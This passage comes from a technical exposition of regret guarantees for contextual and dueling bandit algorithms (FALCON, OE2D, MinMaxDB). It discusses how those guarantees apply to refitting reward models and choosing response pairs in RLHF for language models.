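So the model can evaluate a policy accurately if the algorithm often took the actions the policy would have taken. Inverse gap weighting bounds the first factor. For any action other than the predicted best, $1/p_m$ equals $K$ plus $\gamma_m$ times the action's predicted gap, and for the predicted best it is at most $K$. Averaged over contexts, the factor is at most $K + \gamma_m \widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_m(\pi)$, where $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_m(\pi)$ is the policy's regret according to the model frozen in epoch $m$.

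Suppose $K = 4$, $\gamma_m = 100$, and the refit has an excess risk of 0.00005. For the policy that always chooses the action with the highest reward predicted by the frozen model, the refitted model's estimate of the average reward is within 0.014 of the truth. For a policy whose actions have predicted rewards 0.4 below the best under the frozen model, the error could reach 0.047. Estimates are less precise for policies with low predicted reward, but less precision is enough for FALCON there because a policy that appears to lose 0.4 per round is unlikely to be the best.

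This reasoning would break down if an early model badly underrated the truly best policy, because the algorithm would then rarely take that policy's actions and might never discover the mistake. Simchi-Levi and Xu rule this out by induction over epochs. They show that every policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \le 2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_m(\pi) + \frac{5.15K}{\gamma_m}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_m(\pi) \le 2\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) + \frac{5.15K}{\gamma_m}.$$

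The best policy has no true regret, so its predicted regret is at most $5.15K/\gamma_m$. The average of $1/p_m$ for its actions is then at most $6.15K$, or about 25 with four responses, however large $\gamma_m$ becomes. FALCON therefore keeps collecting enough evidence about the best policy for the induction to continue to the next epoch. The induction starts from $\gamma_1 = 1$, where both inequalities hold trivially, so $\gamma$ has to start small and rise gradually.

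The predicted regret of FALCON's exploration is at most $K/\gamma_m$, by the same calculation as for SquareCB. The left inequality then bounds the true regret by $7.15K/\gamma_m$ per round. Summing over rounds, with $\gamma_m$ proportional to $\sqrt{\tau_{m-1}}$, gives the $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound.

### Where the proof needs independent contexts

Unlike SquareCB's proof, which works round by round, FALCON's proof bounds the regret in one epoch by the error measured on data from earlier epochs, so the earlier contexts have to represent the later ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz step combines two averages over contexts, which must be taken over the same distribution. The induction compares a policy's true regret with the predictions of several models, so that regret must be one fixed number. If the mix of prompts changes, so does every policy's average reward.

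Suppose all the prompts in one epoch are about cooking and all those in the next are about law. The refitted model can have almost no excess risk on cooking and still rank legal answers arbitrarily. Freezing the model makes this worse, because it isn't updated after its first mistakes. With doubling epochs, the next epoch is as long as all the earlier ones together, so the bad model could stay in use for half of all rounds.

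Even when prompts are independent, the guarantee holds only on average over prompts. Simchi-Levi and Xu note that an offline oracle for a general class typically can't give useful guarantees for each context. A model with a tiny excess risk may be wrong on every prompt of a rare type for a whole epoch. This is consistent with the theorem because rare prompts add little to total regret.

### How many refits

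If epoch $m$ ends at label $\tau_m = 2^m$, a run of 200,000 labels takes 18 epochs. The first epoch has no data to fit, so the algorithm refits the model 17 times, and the last refit comes after label 131,072.

If $T$ is known in advance, the schedule $\tau_m = \lfloor 2T^{1-2^{-m}} \rfloor$ needs even fewer refits. For $T = 200{,}000$, the first four epochs end at about 900, 18,900, 87,000 and 186,500 labels, and a fifth epoch covers the rest, so there are four refits. The number of epochs grows like $\log\log T$, and the regret bound for FALCON increases by a factor of the same order. The drawback is that a weak early model, fitted to about 900 labels, chooses the next 18,000 actions.

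SquareCB would update its oracle 200,000 times on the same run. Using an offline oracle doesn't always reduce computation, though. *Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds* (Xu and Zeevi, 2020) also uses least squares and independent contexts, but its algorithm refits after every label and doesn't randomize. For each new context, the algorithm computes which action each of its past policies would have chosen, then adds a bonus to the predicted reward of actions those policies would rarely have chosen. Its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and Xu and Zeevi argue that smaller constants and the absence of randomization make it preferable in many practical settings. With a reward network, the algorithm would require storing up to 200,000 trained copies and running all of them on every new prompt.

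### All the labels or only the newest

FALCON and FALCON+ differ in what they fit, and each choice needs its own guarantee. The excess-risk definition doesn't cover labels pooled from several epochs, so for the basic version Simchi-Levi and Xu rely on a result specific to exact least squares over a finite class that contains the true function. With high probability, before every epoch $m \geq 2$,

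$$\sum_{t \le \tau_{m-1}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_m(x_t,a_t) - f^*(x_t,a_t))^2 \,\big|\, \text{rounds before } t\big] \;\le\; 225\log\!\big(|\mathcal{F}|\,m\log(\tau_{m-1})/\delta\big).$$

Each term is the error on a fresh context and a fresh action drawn by the exploration rule used in round $t$, so the inequality bounds the error averaged over all past exploration rules. Its proof uses concentration inequalities for dependent sequences.

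FALCON+ needs only the excess-risk guarantee. It allows infinite classes, inexact fits, and misspecification if $\mathcal{E}$ includes the resulting error. In exchange, it discards every label from before the latest epoch, which is half of them when each epoch is twice as long as the last. If excess risk is proportional to $1/n$, halving the data doubles the excess risk and multiplies the regret by about 1.4.

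The loss is much greater if the epochs don't grow. Suppose a developer refits every 25,600 choices, as in the DeepMind experiments, for a total of seven refits in 200,000 labels. A model fitted to all past data keeps improving, and FALCON's analysis still works, apart from the extra regret from a long first epoch. But a model fitted only to the newest 25,600 labels has about the same excess risk after the seventh refit as after the first, so its regret bound grows in proportion to $T$.

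So the theorem is narrower for the practice that makes better use of the labels. Simchi-Levi and Xu say they use only the last epoch's data to avoid a more complicated argument about dependent data, so the restriction may come partly from how they prove the theorem. The rest of their proof would work for any training procedure that satisfied a pooled bound like the one above. To apply it to a reward network refitted on all past choices, someone would have to prove that bound for the network and its training method.

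### OE2D and exploration as coverage

FALCON's proof requires only that exploration have low predicted regret and take the actions of every policy with low predicted regret often enough. At the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Qin and Zhang turned these two requirements into a general algorithm called Offline Estimation to Decisions (OE2D). OE2D uses the same epochs as FALCON and, like FALCON+, fits each model only to data from the previous epoch. It differs in its exploration rule, which it obtains by solving an optimization problem for each context.

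The problem uses a measure of coverage. Let $p$ be the distribution that generates actions, and $\lambda$ a distribution whose average reward we want to estimate. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\varepsilon(p,\lambda) = \sup_{g,\,g'} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\lambda}[g(a)-g'(a)]\big)^2}{\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[(g(a)-g'(a))^2\big]},$$

where $g$ and $g'$ range over the reward functions that the class allows in this context, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Coverage is poor, and the ratio large, if two functions can nearly agree on the actions $p$ generates and still disagree about the reward of $\lambda$. Given the fitted model's predictions $\hat g$, OE2D chooses the $p$ that attains the minimum in

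$$\mathrm{doec}_{\gamma,\varepsilon}(\hat g) = \min_p \max_{\lambda} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}[\hat g] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\hat g] + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\varepsilon(p,\lambda) \Big\}.$$

The largest value of this quantity over all $\hat g$ in the class is the Decision-Offline Estimation Coefficient (DOEC). The maximum is over the alternatives that define regret, which are the single actions for ordinary regret. A small DOEC means that some way of exploring has low predicted regret and still covers every alternative with high predicted reward.

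For $K$ unrelated actions, the ratio for action $a$ is at most $1/p(a)$. With this upper bound in place of exact coverage, the best $p$ makes $\hat g(a) + 1/(\gamma p(a))$ equal for all actions. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\nu + \gamma\,(\max_b \hat g(b) - \hat g(a))},$$

with $\nu$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. This is a version of inverse gap weighting, and the value of the problem is exactly $K/\gamma$. In the earlier example with four responses and $\gamma = 100$, the probabilities come out at 0.854, 0.090, 0.032 and 0.024, close to SquareCB's.

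Qin and Zhang prove that computing coverage exactly is NP-hard for some function classes, even when each function is easy to evaluate and there are only two actions. OE2D can therefore use any tractable upper bound on coverage instead. The regret theorem also holds for approximate solutions, with the value they achieve replacing the DOEC.

### The link to online oracles

Theorists already had a similar coefficient for online oracles. Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced the Decision-Estimation Coefficient (DEC) in 2021. For ordinary regret it is the largest value over $\hat g$ of

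$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat g) = \min_p \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[ \max_{b} g(b) - g(a) - \gamma\,\big(\hat g(a) - g(a)\big)^2 \Big].$$

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures how far regret can exceed $\gamma$ times the squared prediction error if $g$ is the true reward function. SquareCB's single-round inequality bounds this excess by a term of order $K/\gamma$ for $K$ actions. The prediction error is the current model's error on the actions it is about to cause, and only an online oracle limits the sum of such errors. The DOEC has no such error term and depends instead on how informative the actions will be for the next fit.

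Qin and Zhang prove that any exploration distribution that achieves a DOEC of at most $V$ also achieves a DEC of at most $V + 1/\gamma + \gamma\varepsilon$. The reason is short. Let $e^2$ be the expected squared error of $\hat g$ under $p$, and let $\lambda$ be the truly best alternative. The true regret of $p$ is its predicted regret against $\lambda$, plus the error of $\hat g$ on $\lambda$, plus the error of $\hat g$ on $p$. By the definition of coverage, the error on $\lambda$ is at most

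$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Cov}_\varepsilon(p,\lambda)\,(\varepsilon + e^2)} \;\le\; \tfrac1\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_\varepsilon(p,\lambda) + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}(\varepsilon + e^2).$$

The error on $p$ is at most $e$, and $e \le \frac1\gamma + \frac\gamma4 e^2$. The predicted regret and the coverage term add up to at most $V$, and the rest is at most $1/\gamma + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma e^2$.

An exploration rule designed for periodic refits therefore also works with a model updated after every label, so a developer could switch to such updates without changing the form of the rule. Qin and Zhang's theorem doesn't establish the converse, that a rule designed for updates after every label also works with periodic refits.

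### Large sets of responses

A bound proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ is useless if the actions are all the responses a language model could write. Qin and Zhang show that OE2D's regret is of order $\sqrt{S\,T\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, up to logarithmic factors, whenever the relaxed DOEC is at most about $S/\gamma$. Here $S$ is an effective number of actions, which equals $K$ for unrelated actions but can be much smaller if the actions share structure.

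Suppose the reward of each response is $\sigma(\langle\phi(x,a),\theta(x)\rangle)$, where $\phi$ gives $d$ known features and $\sigma$ is a fixed increasing curve. Then $S = \kappa^2 d$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the steepest slope of $\sigma$ to the shallowest. For a logistic curve and scores between −3 and 3, $\kappa$ is about 5.5. $S$ doesn't depend on the number of responses. However, the features must be fixed in advance, and a reward network usually learns its features during training.

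Another option is to compare the learner only with rules that make no response more than $1/h$ times as likely as it is under a base distribution, such as the language model before any preference training. Then $S = 1/h$. Sampling $N$ responses from the base model and keeping the best one never raises a response's probability more than $N$-fold. With $1/h = 16$, the comparison therefore includes choosing the best of 16 samples by the true reward, and the bound is the same as for 16 separate actions. The guarantee is weak against rules that favor responses the base model almost never writes. To include a rule that always gives a response of base probability one in a million, $1/h$ must be a million, which makes the bound 1,000 times larger than for $1/h = 1$.

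Qin and Zhang propose this benchmark for aligning language models. The model is refitted on the order of $\log T$ times, or $\log\log T$ times when $T$ is known. However, the exploration rule has to sample each response with a probability that depends on its predicted reward and a normalizing constant for the prompt. With text responses, a developer could only estimate that constant from samples.

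### When the distribution of contexts drifts

OE2D can also handle a limited change in the contexts. Its analysis first bounds regret on each context separately, in terms of the model's squared error on that context, and averages over contexts only at the end. The average can therefore use a different distribution from the one that generated the training data, at a price. Suppose there is a reference distribution such that, in every round, each context is between $1/A$ and $A$ times as likely as under the reference. Qin and Zhang then obtain regret of order

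$$\sqrt{A^3\,S\,T\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and they believe it is the first result for offline oracles beyond identically distributed contexts. The model's error under the reference distribution can be $A$ times its error on the training contexts, which multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{A}$. Converting regret under the reference distribution back to the contexts that actually arrive multiplies it by $A$ again. The exploration parameter must also take account of $A$. The published corollary multiplies $\gamma$ by $\sqrt{A}$, but the terms in its proof balance only if $\gamma$ is divided by $\sqrt{A}$, which makes the algorithm explore more.

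If one type of prompt grows from 0.1% to 10% of traffic, $A$ is at least 10 and the bound becomes about 32 times larger. No finite $A$ works if a new type of prompt appears that could not have occurred in earlier epochs.

The result helps even less if the language model itself changes. If we treat the candidate responses as part of the context, as we could with SquareCB, each update to the language model shifts the context distribution. If an update makes every token of some 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely, so $A$ is at least 130 and the bound grows by a factor of about 1,500. Treating responses as actions avoids this, since only the prompts need a stable distribution. But the exploration rule must then determine how likely each response is, so those probabilities can't come from a separately trained language model that changes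 within an epoch.

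## Pairwise comparisons under each kind of oracle

SquareCB, FALCON and OE2D observe the reward of each action they take. An algorithm for preference data instead has to choose pairs of responses and learn only from a rater's report of which one won. Saha and Krishnamurthy solve this problem with an online oracle, and Saha and Schapire with an offline one. Both methods allow any pattern of preferences, including patterns that no reward model can reproduce.

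### Preferences without scores

Saha and Schapire use an example with five items, which we can treat as responses A to E. A beats B in 53% of duels, and B beats E in 61%. Under Bradley–Terry, A would therefore beat E in 64% of duels, but in the example it wins only 60%. The table shows each pair's margin, which is the row's chance of winning minus the column's. The last column shows the probability that Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm would pick each response, as explained below.

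| | A | B | C | D | E | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| B | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| D | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| E | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |

If the learner draws both responses independently from a distribution $p$, the best-response regret of a round is

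$$\max_i \sum_b f^*(x)[i,b]\,p(b),$$

the margin by which the strongest opponent beats a random draw from $p$. Always showing A twice has zero regret. Always showing A beside E costs 0.10 per round, because A ties with itself and beats E by 0.20. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) also describes a more lenient measure, weak regret, which counts only the better response of the pair, so showing A beside E costs nothing. Best-response regret makes sense when users read both responses. A developer who buys comparisons only as training data may care less about the quality of what raters see.

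With cyclic preferences, the learner has to randomize. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. For any fixed pair the learner shows, some opponent beats the two responses by an average margin of at least 1/2. But if the learner draws both responses uniformly at random, every opponent wins as often as it loses. Best-response regret is then zero because it averages over the learner's random choices.

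### Two draws from one distribution

Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, asks the online oracle for the predicted margin $\hat Y[a,b]$ of every pair of responses. It then finds a distribution $p$ such that, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_b \hat Y[i,b]\,p(b) + \frac{2}{\gamma\,p(i)} \le \frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$

Finally it draws two responses independently from $p$, shows them to the rater, and updates the oracle with the result.

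The sum is the margin by which the oracle predicts $i$ will beat a random draw from $p$. The other term on the left grows as $i$ becomes rarer, so the algorithm can make a response rare only if the oracle predicts that it will lose. This is a min-max problem in which the learner chooses $p$ to minimize the left side and an opponent chooses $i$ to maximize it. The minimax theorem lets us reverse the order, so that the learner chooses $p$ after seeing the opponent's distribution. The learner can then copy that distribution, which makes the expected margin zero. Saha and Krishnamurthy use this argument to prove that a suitable $p$ exists whenever $\gamma \ge 2K$.

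We can also describe the best $p$ directly. If we multiply the left side by $p(i)$ and add over all responses, the margins cancel and $2K/\gamma$ remains. No distribution can therefore make the largest left side smaller than $2K/\gamma$, and the best one makes them all equal to it. This gives

$$p(i) = \frac{1}{K + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\ell(i)},$$

where $\ell(i)$ is the predicted margin by which $i$ loses to a random draw from $p$. This is inverse gap weighting with the gap measured against $p$ itself, so it works even if no response is best.

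The probabilities in the table are the solution for $\gamma = 100$, assuming the oracle predicts the margins correctly. The two draws are the same response in about 28% of rounds. At $\gamma = 1{,}000$, A's probability rises to 0.92, and the two draws are the same in about 84% of rounds. A developer could skip the rater in those rounds and so collect far fewer labels than the number of rounds $T$.

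The regret proof resembles SquareCB's. The true margin of $i$ against $p$ equals its predicted margin plus the average error on pairs that contain $i$. Replacing that error with a squared error, as in SquareCB's proof, costs an extra $1/(\gamma p(i))$, which the penalty in the sampling rule covers. The round's regret is therefore at most

$$\frac{5K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim p}\Big[\big(\hat Y[a,b] - f^*(x)[a,b]\big)^2\Big].$$

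With $\gamma = \sqrt{20KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, adding up the rounds bounds the best-response regret by

$$\sqrt{5KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} \quad\text{for } T \ge 4K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

Pairwise comparisons have the same regret rate as observed rewards, up to constants. With four responses, 1,000 functions and 200,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 7,400, or an average margin of 0.037 per round.

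The proof doesn't use the distribution of contexts. It also doesn't need one fixed preference function, as long as the oracle's predictions stay close to the current preferences. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that the bound can therefore cover slowly changing preferences if the oracle can track them. They also note that without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee best-response regret that grows more slowly than $T$. An algorithm can still achieve the weaker goal of competing with the best policy from a fixed set.

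### From choices to probabilities and rewards

MinMaxDB's oracle can be any model that predicts a pair's margin. A network that reads both responses at once could represent cyclic preferences, but most developers use a Bradley–Terry reward model, which can't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual training loss for one comparison, $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

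To connect this loss to squared error, let $P^*$ be the true probability of a choice and $\hat P$ the model's. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the log loss splits into an entropy, which no model can reduce, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = P^*\log\frac{P^*}{\hat P} + (1-P^*)\log\frac{1-P^*}{1-\hat P}.$$

$D$ is the model's expected excess log loss. Pinsker's inequality gives $D \ge 2(\hat P - P^*)^2$. The margin is $2P-1$, so its squared error is at most $2D$.

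This step works for either oracle, so the training loss is the same in both cases. If an online learner's expected total log loss exceeds the true model's by at most $L$, its expected total squared margin error is at most $2L$. Exponential weights has $L \le \log|\mathcal{F}|$, which gives the $2\log|\mathcal{F}|$ in the example above. For an offline oracle, an average excess log loss of $D$ on fresh draws gives an excess risk of at most $2D$.

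Going on to reward differences costs more. Write $d^*$ for the true difference between two scores and $\hat d$ for the model's. Then

$$D \ge \frac{s}{2}\,(\hat d - d^*)^2,$$

where $s$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve between $d^*$ and $\hat d$. The slope at any point is $P(1-P)$, which shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes certain.

Suppose the model's excess log loss on a pair is 0.0002. At even odds, this means a loss of 0.6933 when the smallest possible is 0.6931. Whatever the true odds, the model's choice probability is then within 0.01 of the truth. The table shows roughly how large the error in the score gap can be, and how many choices on a single pair are needed to estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.1.

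| True score gap | Chance the better response wins | Slope | Possible error in the gap | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.045 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.09 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 15,000 |

If we knew only that the predicted probability was within 0.01 of the true one, the result would be worse. For a true gap of 5, the model's estimate could be as low as 4.1 or arbitrarily high, because the true probability is 0.993, which is less than 0.01 below 1. Log loss prevents this by penalizing overconfidence heavily.

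*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces a weakness of earlier RLHF theory to this step. The earlier proofs divide the error in choice probabilities by the slope, so the number of comparisons they require grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The problem also affects algorithm design. Many methods compare a response from the current language model with one from the original model. As the current model improves, its responses win nearly every comparison, and the labels give little information about how to improve it further.

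Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead takes the second response from a frozen copy of the language model and periodically replaces that copy. The two responses then stay closer in quality, and the required number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. MinMaxDB has a similar advantage because it draws both responses from the same distribution, which gives good responses increasing probability.

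For a small set of candidates, Saha and Krishnamurthy's bound already avoids the exponential factor, because the learner only has to learn which response wins, without knowing how much better it is. Under Bradley–Terry, a response whose score is $g$ below the best loses to it by a margin of $\tanh(g/2)$. If no gap exceeds $R$, then $g \le \frac{R}{\tanh(R/2)}\tanh(g/2)$, so the average reward lost is at most $R/\tanh(R/2)$ times the best-response regret. For $R = 5$ this factor is about 5.1, so the margin of 0.037 per round in the example above corresponds to a loss of at most 0.19 in score.

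This is consistent with a lower bound from Oh (2026) that grows like $1/\kappa$ for duels whose outcomes depend on linear scores, where $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the slope of the curve that turns scores into probabilities. That bound's condition also allows curves that are nearly flat everywhere, for which even close duels carry little information. The logistic curve is steepest when the two scores are equal, so a learner can avoid the flat part by comparing similar responses.

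### Refitting between epochs of duels

FALCON's proof shows that a frozen model's estimate of every policy's regret is accurate to within a factor of two, plus a small term. For general preferences, no algorithm with low regret can guarantee this. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove it with an example of three responses, in which A always beats B, A ties with C, and B beats C by a small unknown margin $\epsilon$. The regret of always choosing C is $\epsilon$, because B is C's strongest opponent. To estimate $\epsilon$, the learner must compare B with C, but every duel that includes B adds at least 1/2 to the regret, because A always beats B. Estimating $\epsilon$ as accurately as FALCON's proof requires would take a number of such duels proportional to $T$.

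Saha and Krishnamurthy present this as an obstacle to algorithms that don't assume realizability. The obstacle remains under realizability, because $\mathcal{F}$ can contain the true matrix and others that differ from it only in $\epsilon$. The example rules out one method of proof, but it doesn't rule out every algorithm with an offline oracle.

Bradley–Terry does remove the obstacle. If A ties with C and A beats B, then C must beat B by the same margin, so the learner never has to compare B with C. FALCON's main step then works for duels, provided that contexts are independent draws and the model stays frozen during each epoch. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the error in the fitted score of response $a$. If both responses come independently from $p$, then

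$$\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim p}\big[(\Delta(a)-\Delta(b))^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim p}\big(\Delta(a)\big).$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change regret, so we can shift the fitted scores until their average error under $p$ is zero. Their mean squared error is then half the mean squared error in score differences, and the rest of FALCON's argument is unchanged. A run of 200,000 rounds would again need 17 refits on the doubling schedule.

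This argument depends on accurate reward differences, so the flat part of the logistic curve matters here. The regret bound contains a factor $1/\sqrt{s}$, which is about 4.7 if the true and fitted differences stay below 3 and about 12 if they can reach 5. MinMaxDB avoids this factor because it works with margins, but it needs an online oracle.

Saha and Schapire use an offline oracle without assuming that scores exist. Their algorithm chooses actions by solving a regularized min-max problem. A differently titled version of the work, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression*, gives a best-response regret bound of order $K\sqrt{T}$ for $K$ responses, up to logarithmic factors, with a term for the oracle's performance. In their experiments, the algorithm had significantly lower regret than existing baselines.

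The factor $K$ is plausible because there are about $K^2$ pairs to learn. With $T$ labels spread evenly over them, the error in each margin would be about $K/\sqrt{T}$, and an error of that size in every round adds up to $K\sqrt{T}$. For a single unknown matrix with no contexts, Saha and Krishnamurthy get the same order with an algorithm based on confidence intervals, although the best possible rate in that setting is $\sqrt{KT}$. Their MinMaxDB bound is of order $K^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ in the same setting, because the regression regret grows like $K^2$ when the matrix entries are unrelated.

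### When an action is a whole response

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats language-model alignment as a contextual dueling bandit with a finite set of actions. The set is finite if text length is limited, but it is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. No margin exceeds 1, so regret cannot exceed $T$, and MinMaxDB's bound is informative only if $T$ is larger than $5K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. With a regression regret of 13.8, that requires about 280 rounds for 4 responses, 1,100 for 16, and 69,000 for 1,000. Guaranteeing an average margin of 0.1 requires a hundred times as many rounds. If every possible response were an action, the bound would require more data than anyone could collect.

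A developer can keep $K$ small by sampling a few candidates for each prompt and choosing the pair from those. The candidates can differ from prompt to prompt because the oracle generalizes across them through the function class. With 16 candidates, a reward model needs 16 evaluations per prompt, while a network that takes pairs as input needs up to 120. As with SquareCB, the regret bound covers only the choice among the sampled candidates.

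The alternative is to assume that similar responses have similar rewards. Saha and Schapire also cover continuous actions, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors. To use this result for text, a developer would represent each response by a list of $d$ numbers, such as the activations in one layer of a network, and $d$ would replace the number of responses in the bound. Preferences would have to depend on those numbers in a way the function class can represent.

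Even then $d$ has to be fairly small. Oh's lower bound for linear scores is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, so the $\sqrt{dT}$ rate presumably leaves out a second factor of $\sqrt{d}$ that comes from the oracle's error. With 4,096 features and 200,000 rounds, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 29,000, or 0.14 per round. But $d\sqrt{T}$ is about 1.8 million, nine times the number of rounds, so a bound of that size guarantees nothing. With 50 features, $d\sqrt{T}$ would be about 22,000, or 0.11 per round.

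*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a bound for Bradley–Terry preferences that contains neither $K$ nor a number of features. It measures regret on an objective that rewards good responses but penalizes the language model for moving away from a reference model. The bound is

$$4\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,\log(N_{\mathcal{R}}T/\delta)\;d_{\mathrm{BT}},$$

where $N_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the size of the reward class and $\eta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. The last factor, $d_{\mathrm{BT}}$, is a version of the eluder dimension. It measures how often a new input can separate reward functions that nearly agree on all earlier inputs.

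This replaces the number of responses with the eluder dimension and a factor that depends on $\eta$, both of which can be large. The factor is about 80 at $\eta = 1$ and 1.2 million at $\eta = 5$. The eluder dimension is small for linear functions of a few features, but it grows in proportion to the number of prompts in the earlier class with one false function per prompt. It would grow the same way for a reward network flexible enough to be wrong about each new prompt separately, even with only two candidate responses per prompt.

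## Turning an online guarantee into an offline one, and the reverse

SquareCB and MinMaxDB need an online oracle, while FALCON and OE2D need an offline one. If each guarantee could be converted into the other, a developer could choose any of these algorithms regardless of how the reward model is trained. Converting an online guarantee into an offline one takes a few lines of algebra, with little loss. The reverse is possible in principle, but it requires more than the latest refit of the model, and for some function classes no fast algorithm can do it.

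### Averaging an online learner's predictors

Suppose an online learner makes one pass over $n$ independent examples. Let $f_t$ be the function it would use for predictions just before it sees example $t$, and write $R(f)$ for the excess risk of a function $f$. Since $f_t$ depends only on the first $t-1$ examples, example $t$ is a fresh draw for it. The noise cancels as it did for Assumption 2b, so

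$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t(z_t)-y_t)^2 - (f^*(z_t)-y_t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[R(f_t)].$$

The online guarantee limits the sum of the left sides to $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(n)$. Now let $\bar f$ be the function that averages the predictions of $f_1,\dots,f_n$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\bar f)] \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}[R(f_t)] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(n)}{n}.$$

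Online-to-batch conversion, which Foster and colleagues trace back to 1964, turns an online guarantee into an offline one. With exponential weights over 1,000 functions, one pass over 25,600 labels gives an expected excess risk of at most $13.8/25{,}600 \approx 0.00054$.

FALCON+ requires a high-probability bound. The step in SquareCB's proof that uses Freedman's inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk of $\bar f$ is at most $(2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(n) + 16\log(2/\delta))/n$. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) proves this kind of conversion for every exp-concave loss, including squared loss on a bounded range.

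Converting an online guarantee into an offline one can add a logarithmic factor to the bound. For linear functions of $d$ features, regression regret grows like $d\log(n/d)$, so the converted excess risk is about $d\log(n/d)/n$, while offline methods reach $d/n$. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) finds such a gap when it converts an online method for squared loss. For logistic regression, which uses the same loss as Bradley–Terry models, *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) describes the extra $\log n$ in its converted bound as suboptimal.

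The proof requires low regret only on independent examples. The full online guarantee is stronger because it also covers sequences that depend on the learner's predictions.

### Averaged weights and the last checkpoint

For a reward network, evaluating $\bar f$ takes a lot of compute. If the developer takes a gradient step every 64 labels, a pass over 25,600 labels produces 400 versions of the network, and evaluating $\bar f$ means running all 400 on every response.

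*Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) describes an option that uses fewer resources: picking one of the $n$ predictors uniformly at random. Its expected excess risk obeys the same bound. A developer could choose the random step before training starts and save only that checkpoint. But a single checkpoint may be an unlucky choice, and Markov's inequality guarantees only that its excess risk is within ten times the bound with probability 90%.

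Averaging the weights instead of the predictions would also leave just one network to run, but the proof doesn't cover it unless the loss is convex in the weights, and for a neural network it isn't. For example, a network with two hidden units, hidden weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,-1)$ computes $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. The same network with its units listed in the opposite order has hidden weights $(-1,1)$ and output weights $(-1,1)$, and still computes $x$. Averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Checkpoints from a single training run are usually much closer together than these two networks, and averaging their weights may well work, but a regret bound doesn't guarantee it.

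The last checkpoint, which developers normally deploy, has no guarantee either. Regret adds up errors over the whole pass, and the final predictor adds at most 1 to the total, so a learner can have low regret and still end on a terrible predictor. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (Cutkosky, 2019) fixes this by computing each gradient at the running average of the learner's past iterates. The last average then has the usual guarantee, but the proof again needs a convex problem.

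### One gradient pass per epoch

FALCON+ accepts any training procedure with small excess risk, and the examples from a frozen epoch are independent. A developer could therefore train the next reward model with a single online pass over the examples from the epoch that just ended, and deploy the average of the predictors from that pass. Up to constants, the excess risk after an epoch of $n$ labels is $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(n)/n$.

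Let $n_m$ be the length of epoch $m$, and let each epoch be twice as long as the one before. Substituting this excess risk into FALCON+'s regret bound gives

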